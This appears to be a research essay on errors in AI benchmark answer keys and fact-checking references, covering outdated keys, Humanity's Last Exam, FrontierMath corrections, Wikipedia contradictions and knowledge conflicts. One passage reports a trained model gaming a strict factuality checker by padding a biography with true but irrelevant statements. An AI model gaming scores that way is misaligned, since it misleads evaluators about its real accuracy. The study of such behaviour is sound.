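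Old keys stay in use for a long time. Natural Questions and TruthfulQA each gathered more than 1,000 citations in 2024 alone.

BoolQ also comes with a passage for each question, and the passages go out of date too. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered without the passages, it matched the current answers slightly more often than the key, by about 3 points. With the passages, it matched the key more often, by 12 points. Following the passage would be right in a test of grounding, but in a test of what is true today it makes the model less accurate while raising its score against the key.

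### Doubts about the drift figures

The search program also made mistakes. Annotators compared 105 of its answers with the evidence it had found and judged 89.5% of them accurate. If the other 10.5% all created false disagreements with the key, the true drift in Natural Questions would be about 14% instead of 24%. The annotators checked only whether each answer reflected the evidence, so they would have passed an answer taken from an out-of-date page.

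BoolQ's 64% looks too high. Its questions have yes/no answers, so random guesses would contradict the key only half the time. The figures are also inconsistent. When the key and the current answer to a yes/no question conflict, a model that answers yes or no must agree with exactly one of them. The two conflicted on 64% of the questions, but the published rates for Qwen2.5-7B imply that it agreed with exactly one of them on at most 41%. So some of the answers cannot have been a plain yes or no, and the comparison probably counted some of these as drift.

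The results for GPT-4o-mini are also odd. On Natural Questions, 24.2% of the stored answers were out of date, and the key marked the model wrong for giving a current answer on 24.1% of the questions. If these figures are right, this small model knew the current answer to almost every question whose stored answer was out of date. A more likely explanation is that the search program used GPT-4o-mini to extract the "current" answers from the pages it found. When the model made the same mistake in extracting an answer and in answering the question, the mistake was counted as an error in the key.

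Qwen2.5-14B, which decided whether the program should keep searching, also has high rates. Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer models are affected more because they know more current facts, but three of the other models date from the same month as Qwen2.5-14B. Its larger size may have contributed to its high rates. The results for the six models that had no part in the search are safer to rely on. Those models lost marks for current answers under old keys on 8% to 20% of the changeable questions.

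None of the eight was a large model or a reasoning model. A stronger model with newer training data would probably know more of the current answers and so lose more points when graded against an outdated answer key, unless its developers had trained it on that key.

### A memory that stops

A model that checks claims without searching uses what it learned in training as the reference, so the reference is only as recent as the training data. If the data ended in the winter, the model would tend to reject the claim that Varga heads the Tisza Institute, and might give Kemény as the correct name. The cautious verdict would be "not enough information". To reach it, the model would have to allow for the possibility that the claim is about a time after its training, but the claim contains no date.

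The small models that Jiang and colleagues tested would often have made this mistake. Llama 3.1 8B gave the current answer to only a third of the TriviaQA questions whose answer keys were out of date, and gave the old answer or another wrong one to the rest. As a fact checker without search, it would have judged many true claims against outdated answers.

Search can help, but only if the checker uses it, and a model that is already confident about who runs the institute is unlikely to search.

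### Humanity's Last Exam

Dated labels and regular updates can deal with outdated reference answers. Answers that were wrong from the start are harder to find, and they are most common in the hardest tests.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. One question is about how many tendons a small bone in hummingbirds supports, and another is about which syllables are closed in a verse of a Hebrew psalm. The organisers wanted a final broad academic exam with fixed answers, because models already scored above 90% on the older ones. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the new exam, and the best model available before its release scored 13.4%.

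FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, noticed errors when it ran its agents on the exam's chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that published research contradicts the answers to 29% of the text-only questions in those fields. The organisers then did their own check and estimated 18%. Both estimates were higher than any model's score when the exam came out.

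A team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, later went through the whole exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sorted the 2,500 questions into three groups:

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| sound as published | 668 | 27% |
| faulty, then repaired | 1,143 | 46% |
| undecided | 689 | 28% |

They first asked outside specialists to judge the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several AI models also made eight attempts at each question, and a program compared their answers with the key. Internal reviewers weighed both kinds of evidence and passed a question only if they found no error in its wording or answer and no serious ambiguity.

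Two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections for questions that looked repairable. Each correction had to preserve what the question was meant to test, and reviewers then chose one of the proposals or combined them. Zhai and colleagues attempted this only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where others can reproduce the answer. Questions that depended on unusual assumptions, on sources nobody had consulted or on an unresolved dispute between experts went into the undecided group.

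The 73% in the table includes undecided questions, which may be perfectly good, and repaired ones, so it is not the share of the exam's answers that are false. A repaired question may have been badly worded but had a correct answer, since the team's 19 types of defect include missing conditions, incomplete answers and notation that changes the meaning.

The scores allow an estimate of how many questions had a fault that mattered. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam. On the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, the models gained 30 to 40 points. If the whole improvement came from those questions, the questions made up 18% to 33% of the exam, or about a quarter. The estimate is crude because it assumes that the two versions are otherwise comparable, but it is close to the figures from FutureHouse and the organisers.

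One would also expect these gains if the new answers are correct, and Zhai and colleagues treat them as support for the revision. They are weaker support than they seem, because the audit used the models' attempts as evidence. If the reviewers had accepted a model's confident but wrong answer as a correction, scores would also have risen. The specialists had the final say, which limits this risk but does not remove it.

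The models' attempts also influenced where the reviewers looked. A mistake that the models shared with the author would not have stood out, so some of the 668 questions that passed may still have wrong answers.

### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam required contributors to test each question on several leading models first, and sent it on to human review only if the models got it wrong. A model can be marked wrong because the question is hard or because the answer in the key is false. The filter lets both kinds of question through, but it lets the ones with false answers through much more reliably.

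Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 questions. Suppose for simplicity that each attempt was a separate question and that 5% of the contributors' answers were wrong. That makes 3,500 questions with a wrong reference answer. The models would have been marked wrong on nearly all of them, since a model could match a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. About 27% of the 13,000 questions would then have had a wrong reference answer, even though the contributors were right 95% of the time.

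Reviewers then chose 2,500 of the 13,000 questions. To bring the share of faulty questions back down to 5%, they would have had to accept sound questions at seven times the rate of faulty ones. The reviewers held graduate degrees in the relevant fields, and they gave each question one to three reviews in the first round. But the organisers allowed contributors to draw on unpublished research and required questions whose answers nobody could simply look up. That requirement kept models from finding the answers online and also made the answers harder for reviewers to confirm.

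The filter for multiple-choice questions, which made up about a quarter of the exam, was even more likely to favour errors. It admitted a question if the models on average did worse than random guessing. If a sound question is too hard for the models and they guess among five options, they will be right about one time in five, so the question would often fail to qualify. Models do much worse than that when they all choose the same wrong option, or when they all choose the right one and the answer key is wrong.

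The rewards may have made the problem worse. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and every contributor with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. Contributors had good reason to submit questions that models failed, and they saw the same result whether they had written a difficult question or made an honest mistake. The organisers also advised contributors to alter a question if a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and each alteration could introduce an ambiguity.

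Better models make this kind of selection more dangerous. If the models in the example had solved 95% of the sound questions, only about 3,300 of those would have remained alongside the same 3,500 faulty ones, so more than half of the remaining questions would have had a wrong reference answer. The same arithmetic applies to disputes between a model and a reference, except that here the disputed questions become the test.

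### FrontierMath

FrontierMath grades answers against a key, unlike the Erdős benchmark, which uses machine-checked proofs. Mathematicians wrote its 350 original problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Models submit an exact answer, often a very large whole number, so they cannot score by guessing.

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty because of a fatal ambiguity, a wrong answer or a mistake in the grading program. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) repeated that figure. Staff corrected errors as they found them and at that time knew of uncorrected ones in only 2% of the problems, but Epoch AI assumed 10% to be cautious.

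In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, six times the original estimate, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, leaving 338.

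The research-level problems, called Tier 4, were no more prone to errors than the rest. The changelog lists 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems (38%) as corrected or removed, compared with 128 of the 300 problems in the easier tiers (43%). But faulty Tier 4 problems were much harder to fix. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19, and only 5 of the 128.

So many errors could go unnoticed because people expected models to fail. Someone may recheck the answer key when a model gets an easy question wrong, but a wrong answer to a research problem seems to confirm that the problem is hard. The October article, for example, reported that models had solved 165 of 290 problems at least once. Its guess was that even unlimited attempts would not raise the share above 70%. It allowed 10% for errors, which left about 20% of the problems out of reach for the models of the time.

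With errors in 42% of the problems, that conclusion no longer follows. When a problem's solution is a huge number, a model will rarely match a wrong reference answer, so most of the faulty problems were probably among those that no model had solved. Faults in the test could account for the entire 30% that seemed beyond the models. Some of those problems were surely difficult too, but no one could tell which from the scores.

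Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Every model scored higher on the corrected test, but the ranking stayed much the same. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4. A wrong answer in the key lowers the scores of all good models by roughly the same amount, so a faulty test may still rank them correctly while understating their ability. If 42% of the answers had been unusable, a model that could solve 87% of the problems would have scored about 50%.

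Agreement among models tells an auditor more when the answer is hard to guess. If several models, working separately, all give the same twelve-digit number and the key contains a different one, they cannot have agreed by luck. They may have made the same mistake, as models with similar training sometimes do, but a mathematician has good reason to redo the calculation. On a yes/no question, the same agreement would be very weak evidence of an error in the key, because it could easily happen by chance.

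A January 2026 note in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports an error in the wording of one of the published sample problems. Several models had solved the problem as written and answered 281718171540, which did not match the key because the key contained the answer to the problem its author had intended.

### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Most claims that people check are much simpler than research mathematics, and the reference is more often an encyclopedia. Nobody can check all of Wikipedia against the world, but people can search it for contradictions. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, by Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, describes a program for this called CLAIRE. It takes one fact, searches the rest of Wikipedia for passages that conflict with it, and shows a person the best candidates with an explanation.

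The CLAIRE study drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia of November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed a contradiction in 23. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 points at 99% confidence. If the sample is representative, between 38 and 122 million facts in the English Wikipedia conflict with something else in it. The true rate could be higher, since CLAIRE may have missed some conflicts. People rejected the other 21 flags, which is why a person should check each flag before anyone corrects an encyclopedia or an answer key.

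Contradictions in an encyclopedia end up in the tests that researchers build from it. One claim in FEVEROUS is that the first Duke of Châtellerault was François de Bourbon-Montpensier, in 1492. A table on Wikipedia gives 1492 as the year the title was created, so the annotators labelled the claim supported. But according to the same article's text, François received the title in 1515. He was born in 1492, so an editor probably put the wrong date in the table.

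Semnani and colleagues estimate that 7.3% of the claims that FEVEROUS labels as supported conflict with other evidence in Wikipedia. An annotator who had opened the page with the conflicting evidence could have labelled them refuted. That is about twice the rate for single facts, perhaps because one claim in FEVEROUS often combines several. In AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have one definite answer, 4.0% of the answers conflict with something else in Wikipedia.

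Checkers usually miss these conflicts because they stop at the first passage that settles the claim. To find a contradiction, they have to keep searching after the claim seems confirmed, which people find tedious. In a small trial, eight experienced Wikipedia editors each searched for contradictions in two articles for half an hour, once with CLAIRE and once with whatever other tools they liked. They found 65% more contradictions with CLAIRE. The researchers had picked articles they knew contained several, so editors would find fewer in ordinary use.

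Programs cannot yet do the job without people. When given one fact with a contradiction and one without, the best fully automatic system in the study rated the first as more suspicious 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The study also finds more contradictions in history articles than in mathematics articles, mainly because of conflicting numbers. That is plausible, but the figures are hard to accept. The rates by subject range from 5.6% for mathematics to 17.7% for history, and all of them exceed the 3.3% for the whole sample, which is impossible if they describe the same facts in the same way.

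### From hard tests to ordinary facts

For ordinary facts like those in Varga's biography, a few per cent is a much better starting estimate of the reference's error rate than the 42% from FrontierMath. An encyclopedia's editors don't choose facts because experts and machines find them difficult, and a reader who knows Szeged can correct her birthplace without any mathematical skill.

But 3.3% is the rate of contradiction, and the rate of error could be lower or higher. When two passages conflict, at least one is normally wrong, but the other may well be right. If exactly one is wrong in each conflict, about half of the facts involved are errors, or roughly 1.6% of all facts. The 3.3% also leaves out errors that no other page contradicts. Varga's birth year appears in only one article, so CLAIRE would have had nothing to compare it with. The method works best on famous subjects, which many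 pages mention, and worst on obscure ones, where fewer readers are likely to notice a mistake.

Wikidata also has errors, such as the founding year of Makran Medical College, which Li had to correct. Li found these errors because the answers were going into a test. A handful of such corrections is not enough to estimate the database's error rate.

The difference between a reference error rate of 1.6% and one of 3.3% matters when the model is accurate. GPT-5.5 Pro got 2% of such facts wrong on Li's questions of middling obscurity. For a model with that error rate, the formula for disagreements implies that the reference is wrong in 45% of them if its own error rate is 1.6%, and in 63% if it is 3.3%. So for facts of this kind, the available measurements are too rough to show whether a checker with no other evidence should favour the model or the reference.

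A reference can also be wrong because it is out of date, but only about facts that can change. Varga's birth year will stay the same, but the institute could get a new head overnight. A single error rate for a whole encyclopedia would therefore overstate the risk of error for birth years and understate it for current posts. A checker would do better to consider the kind of claim and, if it is about who holds a post, check when the page was last edited.

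### When the key is wrong and so is the model

When the reference is wrong, the model may be wrong too. If the encyclopedia gives 1963 and the model answers 1958, both could be wrong. The question may also be so vague that no answer is correct.

The audit of Humanity's Last Exam suggests that models are often wrong on faulty questions too. After Zhai and colleagues corrected the wording or the answer, accuracy on those questions rose by 30 to 40 points. The models still failed many of the corrected questions, unless they had already matched a large share of the faulty answers. For the 689 undecided questions, nobody can yet tell whether a model that contradicts the key should be marked correct.

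A developer therefore cannot correct a score by adding the share of faulty questions to it. Suppose a model scores 50% on a test where 42% of the reference answers are wrong, and it earned all its points on sound questions. Its true score could be anywhere from 50%, if it got every faulty question wrong, to 92%, if it got them all right, and the only way to find out is to mark those questions again.

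Correcting an error sometimes means testing the models again. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems, each worth about two points out of a hundred. In one, the grading program was wrong, so the staff regraded the stored answers and found that five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. The other problem was misstated, so regrading the old answers wouldn't have helped. The staff gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

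## What it means when the reference is silent

Varga's score of 50% came from a strict rule that counts any claim the reference doesn't mention, such as the one about the cello, as unsupported. The main alternative is to mark such claims as undecided and leave them out of the score.

FActScore is strict by design because it has only two labels. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI answers about politics and current events, takes the opposite approach. Its fact-checkers mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicts it and count everything else as true, including ambiguous claims. *Nomad* (2026), which scores AI-written reports, falls in between. It gives a claim a quarter of a point if the claim cites a source but the checker can't retrieve the text.

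Under the lenient rule, the AI judge in NewsBench rejected on average 0.85% of the claims in an answer by GPT-5.5 and 4.3% in an answer by Claude Opus 4.7. The other claims weren't necessarily backed by evidence. The rule also wasn't easy to apply. Agreement between the human experts was only 0.39 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Wilde and colleagues found that the experts mostly disagreed about how strictly to read a claim, such as whether enough governments had openly criticised the UN Security Council to justify "most states".

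### When silence counts as evidence

Silence is evidence against a claim if it is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true. The likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is:

*L* = P(silence | the claim is false) / P(silence | the claim is true).

After a checker finds nothing, the odds that the claim is false are *L* times what they were before. Suppose that 70% of a model's claims about minor chemists are true, and that the model makes three claims about Varga that an encyclopedia doesn't address. With invented but plausible probabilities, they come out very differently:

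| Claim | Silence if true | Silence if false | *L* | Chance that the claim is true, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She won a Nobel Prize | 1% | 100% | 100 | 2% |
| She plays the cello | 95% | 100% | 1.05 | 69% |
| She was born in 1961 | 10% | 10% | 1 | 70% |

Encyclopedias almost always mention a Nobel Prize, so if the article on Varga doesn't, Varga almost certainly never won one. They rarely mention hobbies, so the cello's absence from the article is almost no evidence that Varga didn't play it.

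Varga's article gives no birth year, although nine in ten articles in this example do. The omission is no reason to doubt the model, because an editor who doesn't know the year leaves it out whether the model has written 1961 or 1958. Even when a source would normally have recorded a fact, its silence counts against a claim only if that silence is more likely when the claim is false.

The table assumes that the checker has read the whole article. If the checker runs a search that finds an existing mention only three times in four, it would find no mention of a real Nobel Prize 26% of the time. When the search finds nothing, the claim would still have a 38% chance of being true.

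### An encyclopedia written from memory

LLMpedia, the encyclopedia that Saeed and Razniewski had models write from memory, gives an idea of how many claims end up undecided. It has about 1.3 million articles. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million, and Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 about 120,000 each in the main runs. Each model started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote about the people and things that article linked to, and continued from there. The subjects therefore came from the models' own associations rather than a researcher's list of questions.

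Saeed and Razniewski checked 1,000 randomly chosen GPT-5-mini articles. Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects. For each of these, an AI judge, GPT-4.1 nano, extracted up to ten claims and compared them with the Wikipedia article. Averaged over the 567 articles, 68.4% of the claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% were undecided.

The judge was instructed never to treat silence as refutation. A program also searched the judge's explanations of its "refuted" verdicts for phrases such as "does not mention", and changed the verdict to undecided when it found one. This changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

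The share of undecided claims grew as the model moved away from Bush. One link away, Wikipedia covered all ten sampled subjects and supported 94% of the claims about them. Six links away, it covered 51% of the subjects, supported 56% of the claims and left 43% undecided. The refuted share never rose above 2%.

The verdicts don't establish Saeed and Razniewski's interpretation, which is that the model does not state more falsehoods about obscure subjects and that the evidence doesn't cover what the model has learned. A short article contradicts very little, so an invented detail about an obscure subject will usually be marked undecided, just as a true one will. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge this ambiguity in their description of the public website.

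### Checking the judge

To test the AI judge, Saeed and Razniewski showed a human annotator 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each kind, along with the claims and the Wikipedia evidence. The annotator agreed with 29 of the "supported" verdicts, 27 of the "refuted" ones and 31 of the "undecided" ones. Agreement might have been lower if the annotator hadn't seen the verdicts first.

The disagreements between the annotator and the judge don't cancel out across the audit, although Saeed and Razniewski argue that they largely do because the two had similar totals. The sample contained equal numbers of each verdict, whereas the audit has more than twice as many supported claims as undecided ones. If 4 in 33 "supported" verdicts are wrong, the supported share loses about 8 points, and mistakes among the other verdicts could add back at most 2. The share would then be between 60% and 62% instead of 68.4%,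 though four errors are too few for a firm correction.

It also matters whether those four claims were false or undecided. If one was false, the same calculation would put the share of false claims at about 3% instead of 1.2%. The published totals don't settle this, because they contradict the agreement rates. According to the totals, the annotator refuted 24 claims, but according to the agreement rates, the annotator agreed with 27 of the judge's refutations.

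### Searching by name alone

Because LLMpedia's checker searches only for the subject's name, it finds only pages about that subject. If Wikipedia mentioned Varga's cello in an article on her quartet but not in her own, the claim would stay undecided. The search may also return a page about the wrong person when several people share a name.

One article on the LLMpedia website covers the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a scholarly society. Wikipedia's article on the meeting supported four of the ten claims checked from the LLMpedia article and left six undecided. The checker then found support for five of those six on a set of approved websites, so Wikipedia had left those five undecided only because its article was incomplete.

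Saeed and Razniewski also found usable pages on the approved websites for 311 of the 433 sampled subjects that Wikipedia lacks. Those pages supported 57.6% of the claims, refuted 0.6% and left 41.8% undecided. The score excludes the other 122 subjects, which probably include a disproportionate number of invented ones, since Saeed and Razniewski warn that some subjects on their site may not exist. Counting every claim about those 122 as unsupported would lower the supported share to about 41%.

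### One set of verdicts, three scores

For the same verdicts, the score depends heavily on the rule for counting undecided claims. A strict rule gives GPT-5-mini 68.4% on the subjects that Wikipedia covers. Leaving out the undecided claims raises its score to 68.4 / (68.4 + 1.2), or 98.3%. (Saeed and Razniewski publish 97.1% because they compute this share for each article and then average.) Giving each undecided claim a quarter point, as *Nomad* does, would make the score 76%.

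The results of an earlier project, GPTKB, show that the rule can also change which model looks better. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o mini for facts about Bush in a fixed form, such as "Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize". They then asked about every new name in the answers and collected 101 million facts on 2.9 million subjects.

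To check 1,000 of these facts, they searched the web for the subject together with the claimed object, here "Nelson Mandela" and "Nobel Peace Prize". Including the object makes a relevant page easier to find than in LLMpedia's search by name, but it also favours pages that agree with the claim. A second model read excerpts from the top five results for each fact and labelled 31% of the facts true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false.

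Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, repeated the exercise with the stronger GPT-4.1. This time 75.5% of the facts came out as true, 5% as plausible and 19.5% as false. If "plausible" counts as undecided and "implausible" as false, the three rules give these scores:

| Treatment of undecided claims | LLMpedia, GPT-5-mini | GPTKB, GPT-4o mini | GPTKB v1.5, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
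| count against the model | 68.4% | 31% | 75.5% |
| left out | 98.3% | 79% | 79% |
| count in the model's favour | 98.9% | 92% | 80.5% |

Under the strict rule, GPT-4.1 is more than twice as accurate as GPT-4o mini. The two are equally accurate if the undecided facts are left out, and GPT-4.1 is less accurate if those facts count as correct.

GPT-4.1 probably does know more. In a separate comparison by Hu and colleagues, web searches confirmed 38% of the facts from GPT-4o mini and 78% of those from GPT-4o, a larger model of the same generation. But some of the 19.5% may have been undecidable rather than false. When people checked 100 of GPT-4.1's facts, they judged 75% correct and only 14% incorrect. They could not decide the rest, mostly because parts of those facts made no sense.

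### Where a false claim came from

Professional fact-checkers regularly refute claims that no source contradicts. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) discusses the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had published a statement that vaccine makers would spare the sharks. Credible outlets would probably have reported a slaughter on that scale, so their silence was some evidence against the claim. PolitiFact also found that people believed the claim because they assumed the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks, and it refuted that assumption.

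Glockner and colleagues studied how PolitiFact and Snopes, another fact-checking site, had refuted 75 false or mostly false claims:

- In 35 cases, they showed that the reasoning or the evidence behind the claim was wrong.
- In 14, they traced the claim to a source that nobody should have believed, such as a satirical article.
- In 20, they found evidence that contradicted the claim itself.
- In five, they rejected the claim because no trusted evidence supported it.
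- In one, they relied entirely on experts' statements.

In 49 of the 75 cases, about two thirds, the fact-checkers had to know where the claim came from, and they seldom relied on the reference's silence alone.

A program that searches documents for the words of a claim can't tell that the claim came from misreading one of them. For example, one false claim, that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts in 2022, came from a misreading of tax legislation. The legislation doesn't deny any plan to spy, so a program that retrieved it would find no contradiction. The legislation refutes the claim only for someone who knows that the claim was about it.

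Automatic checkers had seemed to succeed anyway because their evidence often contained the answer. Glockner and colleagues examined 16,244 false or misleading claims in MultiFC, a widely used dataset. For 69.7% of them, the stored search results included a fact-checker's article or a report of its verdict. A model trained on this dataset matched PolitiFact's rating on 59% of the test claims with such leaked evidence and on only 26% of the rest.

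Those programs date from 2022. Current models that search the web in several steps can sometimes trace an error to its origin, as Caulfield's did with the Nobel ceremony. But Caulfield was investigating a published sentence. When a model states a fact from memory, there may be no post, speech or document to trace it to.

Fact-checkers also choose claims that are likely to be false. Fewer than 10% of the claims PolitiFact checked in 2021 were correct, so someone who rejected every undecided claim among them would rarely be wrong. In the LLMpedia audit, supported claims outnumbered refuted ones by 57 to 1, so doing the same there would probably mean rejecting many true claims.

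### The case for the strict rule

Defenders of the strict rule can argue that a claim nobody can check is of little use to a reader. A journalist profiling Varga can't print that she plays the cello with only a chatbot as the source. If the journalist has to ask Varga anyway, the chatbot has saved little work.

They can also argue that a more lenient rule rewards invention. Varga's biography has three supported claims, two refuted and one undecided. Suppose the model adds four invented details that no encyclopedia would mention, such as that she keeps bees. The strict score falls from 50% to 30%. If undecided claims are left out, the score stays at 60%. If they count as correct, it rises from 67% to 80%.

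Models do invent entities. Among the fictional characters in the first GPTKB, Hu and colleagues found some that the model had apparently invented, such as Officer K.I.T.T. XV and XVI. Web searches could not verify the existence of 17% of all the subjects.

A strict score measures the reference as well as the model. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked biographies written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, against both web search results and the Wikipedia articles on the same people. The search results supported 35% of the claims, but the Wikipedia articles supported only 14%. About a third of the claims that failed against Wikipedia had support elsewhere on the web.

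The choice of reference also changed the ranking of models, so it could change which one a developer picks. Amatya and colleagues compared the original Llama with five versions they had trained to be more factual. Two of these scored slightly below the original when the checker used the web, but above it when the checker used Wikipedia.

The checker rejects many claims even when it has the evidence to support them. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where they agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. For the other 35%, it had missed support in the search results. A strict rule counts each of these oversights as the model's error, so a developer who trains a model on such scores may teach it to leave out true but obscure details.

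A model can exploit the strict rule, too, by adding true but useless statements. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one of the trained versions wrote that it had no information about him. It then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, and the checker marked these claims as supported. For each version that gave full-length answers, Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% to 46% of the biographies.

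Publishing all three shares, as Saeed and Razniewski do, serves both sides better than a single score. A reader who needs checkable claims can use the strict figure, and nobody will mistake the undecided 31.7% for falsehoods. *Nomad*'s quarter point is a poor substitute because it gives an unmentioned Nobel Prize the same credit as an unmentioned cello, although an encyclopedia is much more likely to mention the prize. Finding out how many of the undecided claims are true requires checking a sample of them against better evidence.

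### Who is missing from the reference

References leave out some people and places much more often than others. Saeed and Razniewski had DeepSeek-V3 write about the US civil rights movement and about Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. Wikipedia covered 83% of the subjects in the civil rights material and 70% in the colonisation material. Even for the subjects Wikipedia covered, 17.4% of the civil rights claims and 24.8% of the colonisation claims could be neither confirmed nor refuted. A strict rule that counts only confirmed claims as correct would score the model at 80% on civil rights and 73% on colonisation, although Wikipedia contradicted 2.3% of its claims on both topics.

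Many local politicians and other regional subjects have no article in the English Wikipedia. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether Wikipedias in other languages could serve as the reference instead. They rescored biographies that people had already checked against translated articles from eight other Wikipedias. Scores based on English articles were close to the human scores. Those based on French, Spanish and German articles were further off, and those based on Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic articles were the furthest off. The errors grew steadily as the articles got shorter.

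Combining the articles from all eight languages almost eliminated the error. But that works only for people who have articles in several languages, and Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't help when the only article is short. Coverage is also uneven in *FactNet*, the database drawn from Wikipedia and Wikidata, where five languages supply 63.4% of the evidence. When a subject has a page, the page yields usable evidence 79% of the time in languages with many resources and 36% of the time in languages with few.

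Models have gaps of their own. In the first GPTKB, 119,000 entries gave a nationality as American, compared with 7,000 as Indian and 3,000 as Chinese. Judging by first names, 47% of the people seemed to be men and 37% women, a smaller imbalance than in other databases of this kind. If a model writes about women whom the reference omits, a strict rule counts those claims against the model.

*Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia* (Koren, 2025) reports that about 20% of the site's biographies are about women. That figure doesn't show how many women are missing, because for most of history few women could hold the positions that encyclopedias cover. Comparisons within one profession are more informative. PsyPost cites earlier studies of sociology, economics and physics in which male academics were about twice as likely as female ones to have a Wikipedia biography.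 Fortune (2021) reported research finding that editors were also more likely to nominate women's pages for deletion. *Wikipedia's gender gap is reversing* (ThePrint, 2026) notes that the physicist Donna Strickland had no page until she won the Nobel Prize.

The same article, *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026), reports on a study of professors at 146 American research universities, which found that women in biology have been more likely than men to have a biography since 2022. In the older studies, a missing article was weaker evidence against a woman's distinction than against a man's, because Wikipedia left out distinguished women more often than distinguished men. For American biologists, a missing article may now count slightly more against a woman than against a man.

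## How AI judges weigh a source against memory

Suppose a language model is checking Varga's biography, and its training data included a web page, since deleted, that correctly gave her birth year as 1961. The encyclopedia article it has to check against gives 1963. The model will reject the claim "born in 1961" if it follows the article and accept it if it follows its memory. Researchers call this contradiction between a supplied text and a model's memory a knowledge conflict.

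People disagree about whether a judge should follow the article named as its source or allow for a mistake in it. Experiments can show how judges behave, but they can't settle that disagreement.

To create a conflict between a source and a model's memory, researchers first ask the model a question without giving it a source. They then take a passage that answers the question, replace the answer with a false one, and ask again with the altered passage. For example, a model that first said Varga was born in 1961 might be given a passage that says 1963. It followed the passage if it now answers 1963, and its memory if it still answers 1961.

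### Stubborn models and credulous ones

In an early version of this experiment, *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre et al., 2021) swapped names in passages. Its seven models kept to what they had learned in about 47% of cases, according to the summary in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). Two years later, however, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie et al.) used fluent passages that argued for the false answer, and models that saw one such passage adopted its answer about 96% of the time.

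Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the quality of the false passages. Suppose someone changes Varga's birthplace from Szeged to Lisbon but leaves in a sentence about her childhood on the Tisza. A model may notice the mismatch. A passage written from scratch to support Lisbon has no such mismatch. The explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not test it, and the two studies also used different generations of models.

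Xie and colleagues also found that models shown two conflicting passages tended to prefer the one that matched their memory. Fact checkers often face conflicting passages, because a search usually returns several pages.

### ClashEval

If a test contains only false passages, a model can get a perfect score by ignoring everything it reads. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) therefore included cases where the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong.

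They had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions from web pages about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. Each question came with the original passage and with several altered versions. The researchers multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names to three degrees, so that "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface". The six models, all from 2024 or earlier, gave these results:

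| Model | Memory right, passage wrong: followed the passage | Memory wrong, passage right: followed the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted corrections equally often, but GPT-4o was about twice as likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one from a passage. A test with only correct passages would not have shown this difference.

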